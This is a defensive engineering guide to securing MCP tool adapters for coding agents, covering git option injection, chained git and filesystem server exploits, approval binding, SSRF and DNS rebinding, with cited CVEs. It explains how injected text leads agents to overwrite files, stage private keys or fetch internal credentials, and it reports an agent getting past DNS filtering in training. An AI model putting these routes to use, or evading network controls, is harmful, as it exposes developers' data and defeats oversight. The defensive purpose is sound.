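File systems on macOS and Windows usually ignore letter case, so `.env` and `.ENV` name the same file, and a list of forbidden names has to cover every capitalization. Converting every path to lower case doesn't work on Linux, where `/srv/ws/APP` and `/srv/ws/app` are different directories. Opening files through a directory handle leaves the boundary check to the file system, which applies its own case rules.

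Windows also has kinds of path that a check written for Unix won't cover. Neil cites `\foo`, which Go doesn't count as absolute because it starts from the root of the current drive. Network paths begin with two backslashes, and a normaliser that removes one turns them into paths on the current drive. Names such as `NUL`, `COM1` and `CONOUT$` refer to devices in any directory. Go's `filepath.IsLocal` rejects absolute paths, reserved names and paths that climb out through `..`, but it checks only the path's text. An adapter on Windows can use it to give the model a clear error early and still open the file through `os.Root`.

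## Running git commands and changing repositories

`stage_files` passes file paths to git rather than opening the files itself. Git looks up those paths by its own rules, reads settings that aren't in the tool call, and sometimes starts other programs. An adapter can therefore check every path correctly and still not control what git does. Besides the ignored `--repository` setting, Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` has had three published flaws of this kind.

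### Why an argument list is not enough

Most developers know not to build a command by pasting values into a line of text for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell gives characters such as `;` and `$` a special meaning, so a branch name could smuggle in a second command. The usual remedy is to leave the shell out and start git with a list of separate arguments:

```python
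subprocess.run(["git", "diff", "--unified=3", target])
```

Git receives `target` as a single argument, whatever it contains, but treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. If the model sends `--stat` as the target, git prints a summary of recent changes instead of looking for a branch of that name.

This is option injection. Escaping special characters doesn't prevent it, because git receives exactly the value the adapter sent. A closed schema doesn't prevent it either, since `target` is a declared field and `--stat` is a valid string.

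The number 3 in the example is safe even if the model chooses it, because the adapter joins it to the option's name in one list item. Git's manual recommends this form, `--option=value`, for scripts. Values that stand alone in the list, such as branch names and file names, do need protection.

### How git_diff came to overwrite files

CVE-2025-68144 is an option injection in `mcp-server-git`. Cyata published the vulnerable function, which in shortened form is:

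```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

`repo.git` comes from GitPython, a Python library that here runs git with an argument list. The model chose `target`, so it could pass `git diff` the `--output` option, which writes the comparison to a file. If `target` consisted of this option and a path, git overwrote the file at that path, provided the developer's account could write to it. The comparison was usually empty, so this usually emptied the file.

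The option let a tool for comparing versions destroy files. A developer might well have allowed the host to run that tool without asking, because it sounds read-only.

The `git_checkout` tool had the same flaw, according to MITRE's 2025 record of CVE-2025-68144, which classes it as argument injection (CWE-88). Treating it as shell injection, by removing a shell or escaping characters, would not have helped.

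The fix checks the value twice before git runs:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName(target)
repo.rev_parse(target)      # fails unless git knows something by this name
```

The second check, the lookup, is not enough alone because a branch name can begin with a hyphen. King (2019), in *[PATCH 0/3] --end-of-options marker*, a discussion on git's mailing list, explains that the `git branch` command refuses such names, but a lower-level command creates them and a git server accepts them in a push. A contributor with push access could therefore create a branch whose name is also a harmful option. The hyphen check rejects that name. The lookup is still needed because git guesses whether an argument is a revision or a file when the caller doesn't specify, and the lookup refuses a bare file name.

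As with the `--repository` flaw, sources disagree on which version contains the fix. MITRE lists 2025.12.17, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists 2025.12.18. The advice in the CVE record, dated 17 December, is to update "when it is released", so its author was probably predicting the version number. GitLab revised its entry three days later, which is another reason to require 2025.12.18.

### Marking where the options end

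Many command-line programs accept `--` as a sign that no more options follow. In git commands that take both revisions and paths, `--` separates the two. For example, in `git log main -- docs`, `main` is the revision and `docs` is the path. Git still looks for options before the `--`, so the separator stops git from reading a path as an option but doesn't protect the revision.

King added the `--end-of-options` marker to solve this. In `git log --end-of-options "$name" -- docs`, git treats `$name` as a revision whatever it begins with. If no such revision exists, the command fails, which is the safe result.

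Without the marker, an adapter can't rely on git to fail safely. King describes a case in which `--output` takes the place of a required revision. Git empties the named file before it detects that the revision is missing, so the adapter receives an error only after the file's contents are lost.

Git commands gained support for the marker at different times. King (2020), in *[3/3] rev-parse*, extended it to `git rev-parse`, which scripts use to look up revisions, more than a year after the first patch. Until then, when a script used `git rev-parse` to check a value that looked like an option, the command could read it as one. Adapter authors should test the marker with each git command they call and with the oldest version of git they support.

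A list of forbidden options is unreliable because git accepts shortened option names. According to git's manual, many commands accept any unambiguous abbreviation, so `git commit --amen` works like `git commit --amend`. A filter that blocks only the full spelling misses the abbreviation, and a later version of git may change which abbreviations work.

For most operations the adapter can avoid passing the name to the main command at all. It resolves the name to a commit ID and uses the ID from then on. Here `run_git` is a helper that starts git without a shell:

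```python
def commit_id(name: str) -> str:
    if name.startswith("-"):
        raise Rejected("A revision cannot begin with a hyphen.")
    return run_git("rev-parse", "--verify", "--end-of-options",
                   name + "^{commit}").strip()

def show_changes(name: str) -> str:
    return run_git("diff", "--no-ext-diff", "--no-textconv",
                   "--unified=3", commit_id(name), "--")
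```

The suffix `^{commit}` makes the lookup fail unless the name leads to a commit. A commit ID contains only hexadecimal digits, so git can't parse it as an option. The final `--` makes git treat the ID as a revision, even if the workspace contains a file of the same name.

Checkout is an exception because the tool has to pass the branch name. Checking out a bare commit ID leaves the developer on no branch, where new commits are easy to lose. The tool also needs both of the checks in Anthropic's fix.

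### When the library is more permissive than the program

CVE-2026-27735 let `git_add` accept files from outside the repository. The server passed the model's list of file names to GitPython's `repo.index.add(files)`, which stages files using the library's own code instead of starting the git program, as `repo.git` does.

*My Credentials, Please* describes how a path containing `../` could reach files outside the repository, such as an SSH key in the developer's home directory. One internal function returned relative paths without checking whether they stayed inside it. Another read the file and copied its contents into git's object database, where git keeps the contents of every version.

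The response to `git_add` only confirmed that staging had worked, so a test that checked only that response would have found nothing wrong. The key appeared in the output of the next call, `git_diff_staged`, because a diff prints a new file in full. A commit followed by a push could also have sent the key to a remote server.

Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by calling `repo.git.add()`, which runs the git program. MITRE's *mcp-server-git : Path traversal in git_add allows staging files outside repository boundaries* (2026) attributes the flaw to using the library function instead of the program, and GitLab confirms that the program rejects paths outside the working tree. A library that reimplements a program's features may omit its checks, and a missing check is harder to notice than a missing feature because ordinary use doesn't depend on it.

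The switch has a cost, because the program parses options and the library function doesn't. An author who makes the same change has to add protection that wasn't needed before. These are the cases to consider for `stage_files`:

| Path from the model | What `git add` does with it | What the adapter should do |
|---|---|---|
| `../payroll/staff.csv` | Refuses it | Check it anyway, to give the model a clear error |
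| `--force` | Reads it as an option | Put `--` before the paths |
| `*` | Stages every new or changed file, apart from ignored ones | Add the global option `--literal-pathspecs` |
| `src` | Stages everything new or changed in that directory | Accept only regular files |
| `docs/notes.md`, a link to a private key | Stages the link's text, without the key | Refuse links, unless the project needs them |

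The `*` surprises people who expect wildcards to stop working once the shell is gone. Git expands them itself.

### Turning any directory into a repository

The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-68143, is that the `git_init` tool could create a repository in any directory the server could access, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). The server's other tools required an existing repository, so creating one in a directory opened that directory to them.

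Suppose the model creates a repository in the directory that holds the developer's SSH keys. The table follows the next two calls under two possible checks:

| Call | Is the file inside its repository? | Is the repository inside the workspace? |
|---|---|---|
| `git_init` on the key directory | No repository exists yet | No, so the adapter refuses |
| `git_add` on a private key | Yes, so the adapter allows it | No, so the adapter refuses |
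| `git_diff_staged` | Yes, so the adapter returns the key | No, so the adapter refuses |

The check in the middle column is the one that `git_add` needed for CVE-2026-27735. It correctly passes here because the key is inside the repository. But the model chose the repository's root one call earlier, so the check only compares one value from the model with another.

Cyata also found a way to delete files with a sequence of ordinary calls, none of which is a delete command. When git switches branches, it removes from the working directory any file that the old branch tracks and the new one lacks. An attacker could create a repository in the directory that holds a file, commit the file on one branch, and switch to a branch without it. The file would disappear from the directory, although a copy would remain in git's database.

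The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, almost three months before the CVE record appeared, because they intended the server for existing repositories. Removal is the cleanest fix for a tool that few users need. If an adapter has to create repositories, the host can set the parent directory and the adapter can accept only a new directory name from the model.

Other tools can undermine later checks in the same way. A tool that adds a remote (git's name for the address of another copy of the repository) changes where the next push goes, and one that switches branches changes what the next commit builds on. For each tool that alters a repository, the author should list what the other tools rely on about its state. Everything on that list should either come from the host or be checked again at every call.

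### How git runs other programs

Git can start programs that the adapter never mentions. Three mechanisms matter most:

- Hooks are programs in the repository's `.git/hooks` directory that git runs at set moments, such as just before a commit. Projects use them to run a formatter or a quick test.
- Filters transform files on their way in and out of git. A "clean" filter runs when git stages a file, and a "smudge" filter runs at checkout. Git LFS, an extension for large files, uses them to store a short pointer in place of a large file.
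- Some configuration settings name a program. For instance, `core.fsmonitor` can name one that helps git find changed files, so even `git status` may start it. Others choose the program for showing diffs or for connecting to a server.

A filter needs an entry in `.gitattributes`, which assigns it to certain files, and one in `.git/config`, which holds the command to run. This split is a security boundary. Any contributor can change `.gitattributes` in a pull request, because it is an ordinary tracked file. Git never copies `.git/config` from another repository, so a contributor can assign a filter to files but can't supply its command.

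A tool that writes files removes this boundary. `.git/config` lies inside `/srv/ws/app`, so `write_file` accepts it as a path in the workspace and treats it as a harmless text file. The git tool later reads the same text as a command and runs it with the developer's full permissions. Both tools work as designed, and neither can run a program on its own.

Cyata demonstrated this with Anthropic's git and filesystem servers. The team first tried a git hook, which failed because git runs a hook only if its file is marked as executable, and the file-writing tools didn't set that mark. The team then used a filter, which worked because git passes a filter's command to a shell, so no file has to be executable. A later `git_add` call triggered the filter.

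In Cyata's demonstration, `git_init` created the repository. Removing that tool closed only one route, because a coding agent's workspace is normally already a repository. Neither adapter's maintainer can easily see the problem, because they don't know what else the developer has installed. The host has the list of installed adapters, so it is the right place to check for dangerous pairs. Cyata recommends auditing which servers run together and watching for `.git` directories in folders that shouldn't have one.

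### Protecting the .git directory

The file adapter should refuse to write, rename or delete anything whose resolved path has `.git` as a component. It should ignore case when comparing names and, on Windows, also match the short alias `GIT~1`. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, the rule has to cover that directory too. Reading from `.git` is less dangerous, but the configuration may contain a token in a remote's URL.

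A rule that checks only for the name `.git` misses "bare" repositories, which are directories with the internal layout git expects but no `.git` in their path. A contributor can commit such a directory with its own configuration file, and git may use it as the repository when run from inside it. The adapter avoids this by specifying which repository git should use. Developers can protect their own sessions by setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit`.

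A stronger arrangement puts the repository's data outside the workspace. The project's files stay in `/srv/ws/app`, and the directory that would normally be `.git` moves to a place that the file adapter can't reach. The git adapter names both:

```python
GIT = ["git", f"--git-dir={GIT_DIR}", f"--work-tree={ROOT}",
       "--literal-pathspecs",
       "-c", "core.hooksPath=/dev/null",
       "-c", "core.fsmonitor=false"]
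ENV = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin",
       "GIT_CONFIG_NOSYSTEM": "1",
       "GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL": "/dev/null"}

def run_git(*arguments: str) -> str:
    return subprocess.run([*GIT, *arguments], cwd=ROOT, env=ENV,
                          check=True, capture_output=True,
                          text=True, timeout=30).stdout
```

The host sets `GIT_DIR` and `ROOT`. The two `-c` settings turn off hooks and the file monitor for this command, even if the repository's configuration turns them on. The short environment keeps out variables that could also name a program for git to run, and its last two entries make git ignore the system-wide settings and the developer's own. Those settings usually include the developer's name and email address, so the host has to supply them for commits.

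Switching off hooks for the agent's commits also disables useful checks, such as the hook some teams use to keep passwords out of commits. The team can run that check on the repository host instead, or the adapter can run it as a separate step in a sandbox.

Filters are harder to switch off, because git has no single setting for all of them. The adapter can disable every filter by adding the line `* -filter` to `info/attributes` in the repository's data directory, which takes precedence over the project's `.gitattributes`. This also stops Git LFS from working, so git stores the full contents of large files in the history. For a project that depends on LFS, the adapter could instead check the configured filter commands against a short list of approved ones before each operation.

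Overriding dangerous git settings one at a time requires a blocklist, and a new version of git may add a dangerous setting that isn't on it. Controlling who can write to the configuration file is therefore more reliable than overriding its settings.

The adapter can avoid most of this when staging files. It opens the file through its directory handle and passes the bytes to `git hash-object -w --stdin`, which stores them and returns an ID. Then `git update-index --cacheinfo` records that ID under the file's name. Git never looks up the path in the workspace, so replacing the file with a link at the last moment has no effect. Git also applies no filters to data passed this way, so the adapter has to handle line endings if the project converts them. It also has to set the file's mode itself. This takes more code than `git add` and is probably worth it only where untrusted programs can write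 to the workspace.

### Binding an approval to one change

A safe git command can still publish the wrong change because of a check-to-use race, where the check is the developer's review. Suppose the host shows the developer a diff and requests approval to run `open_pull_request`. While the developer reads the diff, a background test rewrites one of the files, or the model amends the commit. If the developer then approves, the adapter sends a change they haven't reviewed.

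The remedy is to attach the approval to an exact description of the change. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that does this and checks an agent's actions just before they take effect. Patches are difficult for such a system because the agent has to base them on bug reports and test logs, which outsiders can influence. CXI therefore allows untrusted text to shape the patch, but requires separate authorisation for what the patch will do to the repository.

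CXI's repository adapter works out that effect and records it. The right-hand column gives the kind of substitution that each item prevents:

| Item in the record | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Repository and workspace | The patch goes to another project |
| Base commit | The patch applies to code that the approver never saw |
| Canonical paths | The change lands in a different file |
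| File modes | An ordinary file becomes executable, or becomes a symbolic link |
| Hashes of the old and new contents | Someone edits the file after the approval |
| Targets of symbolic links | A link leads out of the repository |
| Single-use number | Someone uses an old approval again |

The record also lists the versions of the adapter, the policy and the validation rules, so an approval is no longer valid when any of them changes. CXI hashes the complete record. Just before execution, a ledger accepts that hash once and issues permission to run. Any later edit to the record changes the hash, so the action fails.

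The adapter also rejects some changes outright, including those that use paths leading outside the repository, disable automated tests, add scripts that run when someone installs the package, or add files that contain secrets.

`open_pull_request` can get much of this from git itself. A commit ID is a hash that covers every file's contents, name and mode, along with the commit's history. The procedure could run as follows:

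1. Create the commit and note its ID and the ID of the base commit.
2. Run `git diff-tree -r` on the two IDs. It lists each changed path with its old and new modes and content hashes.
3. Refuse any path or mode that the policy doesn't allow, such as a change to the project's automated build.
4. Show the developer a diff generated from the same two IDs, together with the destination, title and description.
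5. After approval, push that commit by its ID to a new branch. Never push "the current branch", which may have moved.
6. Mark the approval as used, so that a retry can't open a second pull request.

Git computes these IDs with SHA-1 by default. Researchers have produced SHA-1 collisions, although git detects the known method. An adapter that guards something valuable can add a SHA-256 hash of the files.

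If the target branch gets new commits after the approval, CXI's rule would reject the change because its base is out of date. That is right for a tool that merges changes or pushes straight to the main branch, but it may be stricter than necessary for a pull request, since somebody will review the change again before merging. The agent's branch needs more care, because anything the agent pushes there later becomes part of the pull request without a new approval, unless the adapter requires one.

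A pull request's description also needs checking, because some projects run bots that obey commands in a pull request's text. Santos-Grueiro treats copied text as harmless only while nothing acts on it, and as untrusted input again once a bot reads it.

### Tests of the repository adapter

The repository adapter passed all 28 scripted cases. A sandboxed comparison covered risks from bug reports, README files, test logs, package data, tool output and retries. All six unsafe actions went through both with no checks and with schema checks alone. An approximation of an existing method that tracks each argument's origin missed a harmful patch and an unauthorised retry. CXI blocked all six unsafe actions and allowed the six clean ones.

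In the larger test, language models worked on 400 repository tasks with CXI in place:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| CXI could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The change received no authorisation | 61 |
| CXI authorised and ran the change, but the task failed | 35 |

No unauthorised action ran. "Unauthorised" here means contrary to CXI's own policy and validation rules, so the result shows that the system enforced those rules but is little evidence of whether they were good enough. A task also counts as a success for the defence if the model never tried anything forbidden. A separate test gives some evidence of how CXI performs when models do try forbidden actions. Four open models freely composed 240 actions, of which 45 contained a field the model had no authority to set and 16 were calls it had no authority to make. CXI stopped every action of both kinds.

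The 58% completion rate is a more practical concern. The security checks don't explain all the failures, because unreadable output and poor fixes are common without them. The 61 refusals are the closest measure of how much the checks lowered the completion rate, though some of those refusals may have been correct.

An authorised change can still be incorrect. In an audit of 40 further tasks, all passed CXI's checks, but 11 still needed human review, for reasons such as a missing regression test or an installation script.

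Writing the policy took several attempts. Santos-Grueiro's audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems in the first version, nine of them severe. Some rules treated a payload as plain data when it could change behaviour. Other teams would presumably make similar mistakes, and the paper warns that independently written policies need their own review.

CXI also protects only the actions that pass through it. If the host gives the agent a shell tool as well, the model can run `git push` there without the record, the hash or the developer's approval.

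## Making network requests

`fetch_url` connects from the machine it runs on, so what it can reach depends on that machine's position in the network. On the developer's laptop, it can open a test database that listens only on the laptop, an office wiki behind the company's VPN and the router's settings page. A stranger on the internet can't open any of these directly, but if the stranger's web page leads the model to call `fetch_url` with an internal address, the adapter fetches the internal page and puts it in the model's context. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), a confused deputy problem in which the attacker exploits the adapter's position in the network.

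On a rented cloud server, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. It gives programs on the server information about their machine, often including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server fetched any address. On an Amazon machine with the older metadata service, an attacker could use MarkItDown to extract the account's credentials, according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*. Amazon's newer version first requires a PUT request with a special header, which a tool limited to plain GET requests can't send. This is a good reason not to give `fetch_url` arguments for methods or headers.

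### Checking a destination

The order of the checks matters:

1. Parse the URL once, with the library that will send the request. Parsers disagree about unusual URLs. If a backslash comes before an `@` sign, for example, some take the host from the text before it and others from the text after it.
2. Allow only named schemes and ports, such as HTTPS on port 443. This excludes `file:` addresses, which would turn `fetch_url` into a `read_file` without a containment check. Refuse URLs that contain a user name too.
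3. Compare the whole host name with an allow-list. A test for names that end in `example.org` also accepts `badexample.org`, much as a string prefix accepts a sibling directory. This step has to come before the lookup, because a lookup can itself carry data out. If the model puts a secret in front of `attacker.example`, resolving the name sends the secret to the attacker's name server.
4. Resolve the name, which may have several addresses.
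5. Refuse loopback, private, link-local and other non-public addresses. Compare them in binary form, since one address has many spellings. 127.0.0.1 is also `2130706433`, `0x7f000001` and `::ffff:7f00:1`.
6. Connect to the address that passed, without a second lookup, but keep the original host name for the certificate check.
7. Treat every redirect as a new URL and start again from the first step, up to a fixed number of redirects.

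*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) also puts the address check at connection time and advises against following redirects by default. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body.

Go's standard library makes the last three steps fairly easy:

```go
func checkURL(u *url.URL) error {
    if u.Scheme != "https" || u.User != nil ||
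        (u.Port() != "" && u.Port() != "443") ||
        !allowedHosts[strings.ToLower(u.Hostname())] {
        return errRefused
    }
    return nil
}

func checkAddress(_, address string, _ syscall.RawConn) error {
    target, err := netip.ParseAddrPort(address)
    if err != nil {
        return err
    }
    ip := target.Addr().Unmap()      // ::ffff:7f00:1 becomes 127.0.0.1
    if !ip.IsGlobalUnicast() || ip.IsPrivate() || inReservedRange(ip) {
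        return errRefused
    }
    return nil
}

var client = &http.Client{
    Timeout: 20 * time.Second,
    Transport: &http.Transport{
        DialContext: (&net.Dialer{Control: checkAddress}).DialContext,
    },
    CheckRedirect: func(next *http.Request, earlier []*http.Request) error {
        if len(earlier) >= 5 {
            return errRefused
        }
        return checkURL(next.URL)
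    },
}
```

The adapter builds a request, passes its URL to `checkURL` and gives the same request to `client`. Go calls `checkAddress` after the lookup, with the numeric address it is about to use. `inReservedRange` checks for ranges that Go's own tests don't cover.

Suppose the model requests documentation on date formats from `docs.example.org`, which is on the allow-list, and the site's reply redirects to an internal address. In the table, 203.0.113.20 stands for an ordinary public address.

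| Step | First request: `https://docs.example.org/dates` | Redirect: `http://10.20.0.7/admin` |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Host `docs.example.org`, port 443 | Host `10.20.0.7`, port 80 |
| Scheme and port | Pass | Refuse, because it is not HTTPS |
| Allow-list | Pass | Would refuse |
| Resolve | 203.0.113.20 | Already an address |
| Address | Pass | Would refuse, because it is private |
| Connect | To 203.0.113.20, with a certificate for `docs.example.org` | Never happens |

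Any one of three checks would have stopped the redirect. Many fetch tools have only the last, the address check, because people expect them to open any website over HTTP or HTTPS. That check then has to block every unsafe request by itself.

The model should get the same error for every refused destination. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that error messages can reveal which internal hosts and services exist.

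### A fetch server that needed two fixes

`auth-fetch-mcp` retrieves web pages that require a login. Versions before 3.0.1 did not validate URLs, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (May 2026). A call could return cloud credentials, pages from private hosts or data from a database on the same machine. A second tool, `download_media`, saved the response in a directory of the caller's choice, where another user's program might be able to read it. According to the advisory, the attack route is prompt injection, and injected text could trigger a call just by mentioning a private page, because the fetch tool's description included an instruction to use it instead of ordinary fetch tools for any page behind a login.

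Version 3.0.1 added a check for private addresses. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), from August, explains how one notation got past it:

1. The caller supplies the loopback address in a form that IPv6 provides for IPv4 addresses, `::ffff:127.0.0.1`.
2. Node.js's URL parser rewrites this as the equivalent `::ffff:7f00:1`.
3. The check tests whether `7f00:1` is an IPv4 address. As text, it isn't, so the check finds nothing to refuse.
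4. The browser or HTTP client connects to the local machine.

The record lists 3.0.1 as both the version with the faulty check and the fixed version, but its version data list 3.0.2 as the fix. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* also gives 3.0.2, so that is the version to require.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) describes a similar gap in a different fetch server, `mcp-fetch`. URLs put IPv6 addresses in square brackets. The guard left the brackets on, so it did not recognise the address and tried to look it up as a hostname. The lookup returned nothing, which the guard treated as safe. The HTTP client then removed the brackets and connected. As in Anthropic's filesystem server, the code allowed access in a case that its author hadn't planned for.

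The patch for a third server, Markdownify (CVE-2025-5276), checks for private addresses only in the host as written in the URL, so it can't detect a hostname that resolves to 127.0.0.1. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, report a user's comment that the patch inherited every bypass of the project it was based on. They found that four of 41 repaired MCP flaws were still exploitable.

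An adapter can also receive a destination from outside the tool's arguments. `mcp-atlassian`, which connects agents to Atlassian's products, took a server address from the headers of incoming HTTP requests. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that this flaw, combined with another in how the adapter saved attachments, let anyone on the same local network run code on the adapter's machine with two requests and no login. Version 0.17.0 fixed both flaws. Clients have a similar problem, because a malicious MCP server can give them internal addresses to fetch while they set up a login.

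### How common these flaws are

Shi and colleagues collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. They took 35 from the National Vulnerability Database, which they searched in February 2026, and 18 from issues in the repositories of 100 popular servers. Three of the 53 are SSRF and four are DNS rebinding, an attack described below. SSRF's 5.7% share is close to its 4.5% share of the OpenClaw advisories. Both figures have the same reporting bias as the CVE counts. Only about 15% of the 1,856 tools in the same survey give web access, which may partly explain SSRF's low share.

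Testing live servers avoids that bias but introduces others. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven public sources for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran active tests against 414. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SSRF. In one case, the evidence was that a server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request aimed at the cloud metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that it received credentials. The sample also consists of servers open to the internet, and 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth login, so the results are weak evidence about adapters on laptops.

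Shen and colleagues cite a higher industry estimate, that up to 30% of tested servers are vulnerable to SSRF, but don't give the sample or the test. Scan results need particular caution because Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All*, a study of over 19,000 repositories, found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI had identified were exploitable.

### DNS rebinding

Some adapters resolve a URL's hostname, check the address and then pass the original URL to an HTTP client, which resolves the hostname again. The domain's owner controls its name server and can make it return a different address the second time.

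| Moment | `fetch_url` adapter | Attacker's name server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up `pages.example` for the check | Answers 203.0.113.50 and marks the answer as valid for zero seconds |
| 2 | Finds a public address and approves the URL | Switches its answer to 127.0.0.1 |
| 3 | Passes the URL to the HTTP client, which looks up the name again | Answers 127.0.0.1 |
| 4 | Connects to a service on the developer's laptop and returns the page to the model | Has nothing more to do |

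This is a race between checking the address and using it, and the attacker needs little luck to win it because they supply the address at each lookup. `checkAddress` runs inside the connection code so that the adapter connects to the address it checked, without a second lookup.

Requiring HTTPS helps protect local services. They have no valid certificate for `pages.example`, so a client that verifies certificates closes the connection before it sends the request. A strict allow-list also helps, because the attacker would need to control the DNS records of an allowed host.

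### When a web page reaches a local MCP server

DNS rebinding can also let a web page attack a local MCP server, with no model or tool call to start it. Some MCP servers listen for HTTP requests on a port of the developer's own machine. Normally, a browser prevents a web page from reading responses from a different origin (the combination of scheme, host name and port). Suppose an MCP server listens on port 3000, and the developer visits an attacker's page at `http://pages.example:3000`. After the page loads, the attacker points `pages.example` at 127.0.0.1, so the page's next request goes to the MCP server. The browser still sees the same origin, so the page can call tools and read the results.

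Before version 1.24.0, the official TypeScript SDK left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), a server is vulnerable if it uses one of the SDK's HTTP transports on localhost, requires no authentication, and its author has not turned on the protection. Web pages cannot reach servers that communicate through standard input and output, as many local ones do, because those servers have no port.

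He et al. describe the flaw correctly in their analysis, but their case study presents it as a problem with outgoing requests, in which an MCP client reconnects to a hostname that now resolves to an internal service. An adapter author who relied on the case study might harden `fetch_url` but leave the listening port open.

The defence is to check two headers that the browser sets and the page can't change. `Host` carries the hostname from the URL the browser requested, and `Origin` identifies the page that sent the request.

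| Source of the request | `Host` | `Origin` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's agent application | `localhost:3000` | Usually absent | Accept |
| A page that calls 127.0.0.1 directly | `127.0.0.1:3000` | `https://pages.example` | Refuse because of `Origin` |
| A page after rebinding | `pages.example:3000` | `http://pages.example:3000` | Refuse because of either header |

The server has to compare the `Origin` and `Host` headers with fixed lists of allowed values. Comparing the headers with each other fails because they match after DNS rebinding. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to validate `Origin` and return an HTTP 403 error if it is present and invalid. It also recommends authentication, which works because the attacking page has no token, and listening only on 127.0.0.1, which keeps out other machines but not a browser on the same machine.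 The specification doesn't list the `Host` check, but the check is useful with older transports that accept GET requests, since browsers may omit `Origin` when a page sends a GET request to its own origin.

Several SDKs had the same unsafe default. The advisories for the Python SDK (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416*, 2025) and the TypeScript SDK both appeared on 2 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), from April, covers Go SDK versions before 1.4.0. Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* dates the Rust SDK's fix to 9 April. That SDK now accepts only `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1` as hosts unless the developer adds others. The Ruby SDK checked neither header before version 0.23.0 (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), from late August, reports a missing `Host` check in `mcp-go`, a separate Go library.

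MCP Toolbox for Databases added an option for allowed hosts in version 0.25.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-11624* notes that it accepts every host by default and only prints a warning at startup. With any SDK, an author can test whether the server restricts hosts by sending it a request with a made-up `Host` header and checking that it refuses.

### Allow-lists, deny-lists and outbound proxies

Developers can restrict an adapter's outgoing requests with an allow-list of permitted hosts or a deny-list of forbidden addresses. Either the adapter or an outbound proxy, a separate program through which all of the adapter's traffic has to pass, can enforce these lists.

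| Control | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list in the adapter | Misuse of a listed host | The developer has to add each new site |
| Deny-list in the adapter | Forgotten address ranges, and every public site, including the attacker's | Little, since ordinary browsing works |
| Outbound proxy | Whatever its own list permits | Another program to run, and direct connections to block |

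Deny-lists are hard to complete. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists the usual private, loopback and link-local ranges, but not 100.64.0.0/10, which some private networks use and where at least one cloud provider has its metadata service. The guidance does advise against writing the address check by hand. Even a complete list of private ranges misses internal services with public addresses, such as a supplier's system that accepts any request from the company's own network. A deny-list also doesn't stop the agent from sending a file to an attacker's website.

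An allow-list is the better default for a coding agent, which mostly needs a few documentation sites and package registries. It works poorly for a research agent, because nobody can list in advance the sites the agent will need. The best available option for a research agent may be a deny-list in the adapter and another in a proxy, together with tight limits on what else the agent can read.

A proxy can still block requests to internal destinations when the adapter's own check has a bug like the ones above. Model Context Protocol's guidance suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy built for this. The operating system or container must block direct connections so that programs can't bypass the proxy. The proxy must also resolve each name itself and check the address it connects to. With a proxy in place, the adapter's `checkAddress` no longer covers the destination, because it checks only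 the proxy's address.

Proxies are especially useful for adapters that drive a real browser. One page can load dozens of files and run scripts that make further requests, and a check of the first URL covers none of them. According to SecureLayer7, the `auth-fetch-mcp` advisory suggests using a handler in Playwright, a browser-automation library, to rerun the URL check on every navigation. Playwright normally calls such a handler only for the first address in a chain of redirects, so the adapter's author should test it against a server that redirects.

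DNS filtering alone is weaker than a proxy. It blocks lookups of forbidden names, but a program may get around it by using an IP address it already has or by querying another name server. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents got past DNS filtering during training and contacted an outside service.

### Data leaving through an allowed host

An allow-list restricts which sites can receive data, but not which accounts on those sites. If the list includes the repository host because the agent reads documentation there, an attacker can open an account on the same host. If `fetch_url` accepted a request body and headers, an injected instruction could include the attacker's access token and lead the model to use it to post the developer's source code to a public page. The request would pass every check, because the host is on the list, its address is public and its certificate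 is valid. A proxy doesn't help much, because with HTTPS it can normally read the host name but not the path, the body or the account.

Restricting the tool to GET requests blocks the most obvious way to leak data, but a URL can also contain data. The model could put part of a file in a query string, and anyone who can read the site's request logs could then see it. Limiting the length of URLs slows this down but doesn't stop it. For sites with many users, the adapter can also allow only certain paths, such as those under `/acme/app/`, and refuse query strings that aren't needed to read the documentation. Writing to such a site should go through a dedicated tool like `open_pull_request`, where the host sets the repository and the model can't change it or supply a token.

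## Keeping credentials out of what the agent sees

`open_pull_request` needs a token, because the repository host accepts changes only from accounts it recognises. The adapter can use the token without exposing it to the model. Leaving the token out of the schema isn't enough, since secrets also reach the model through results, error messages and files.

### Why a secret in the model's context counts as disclosed

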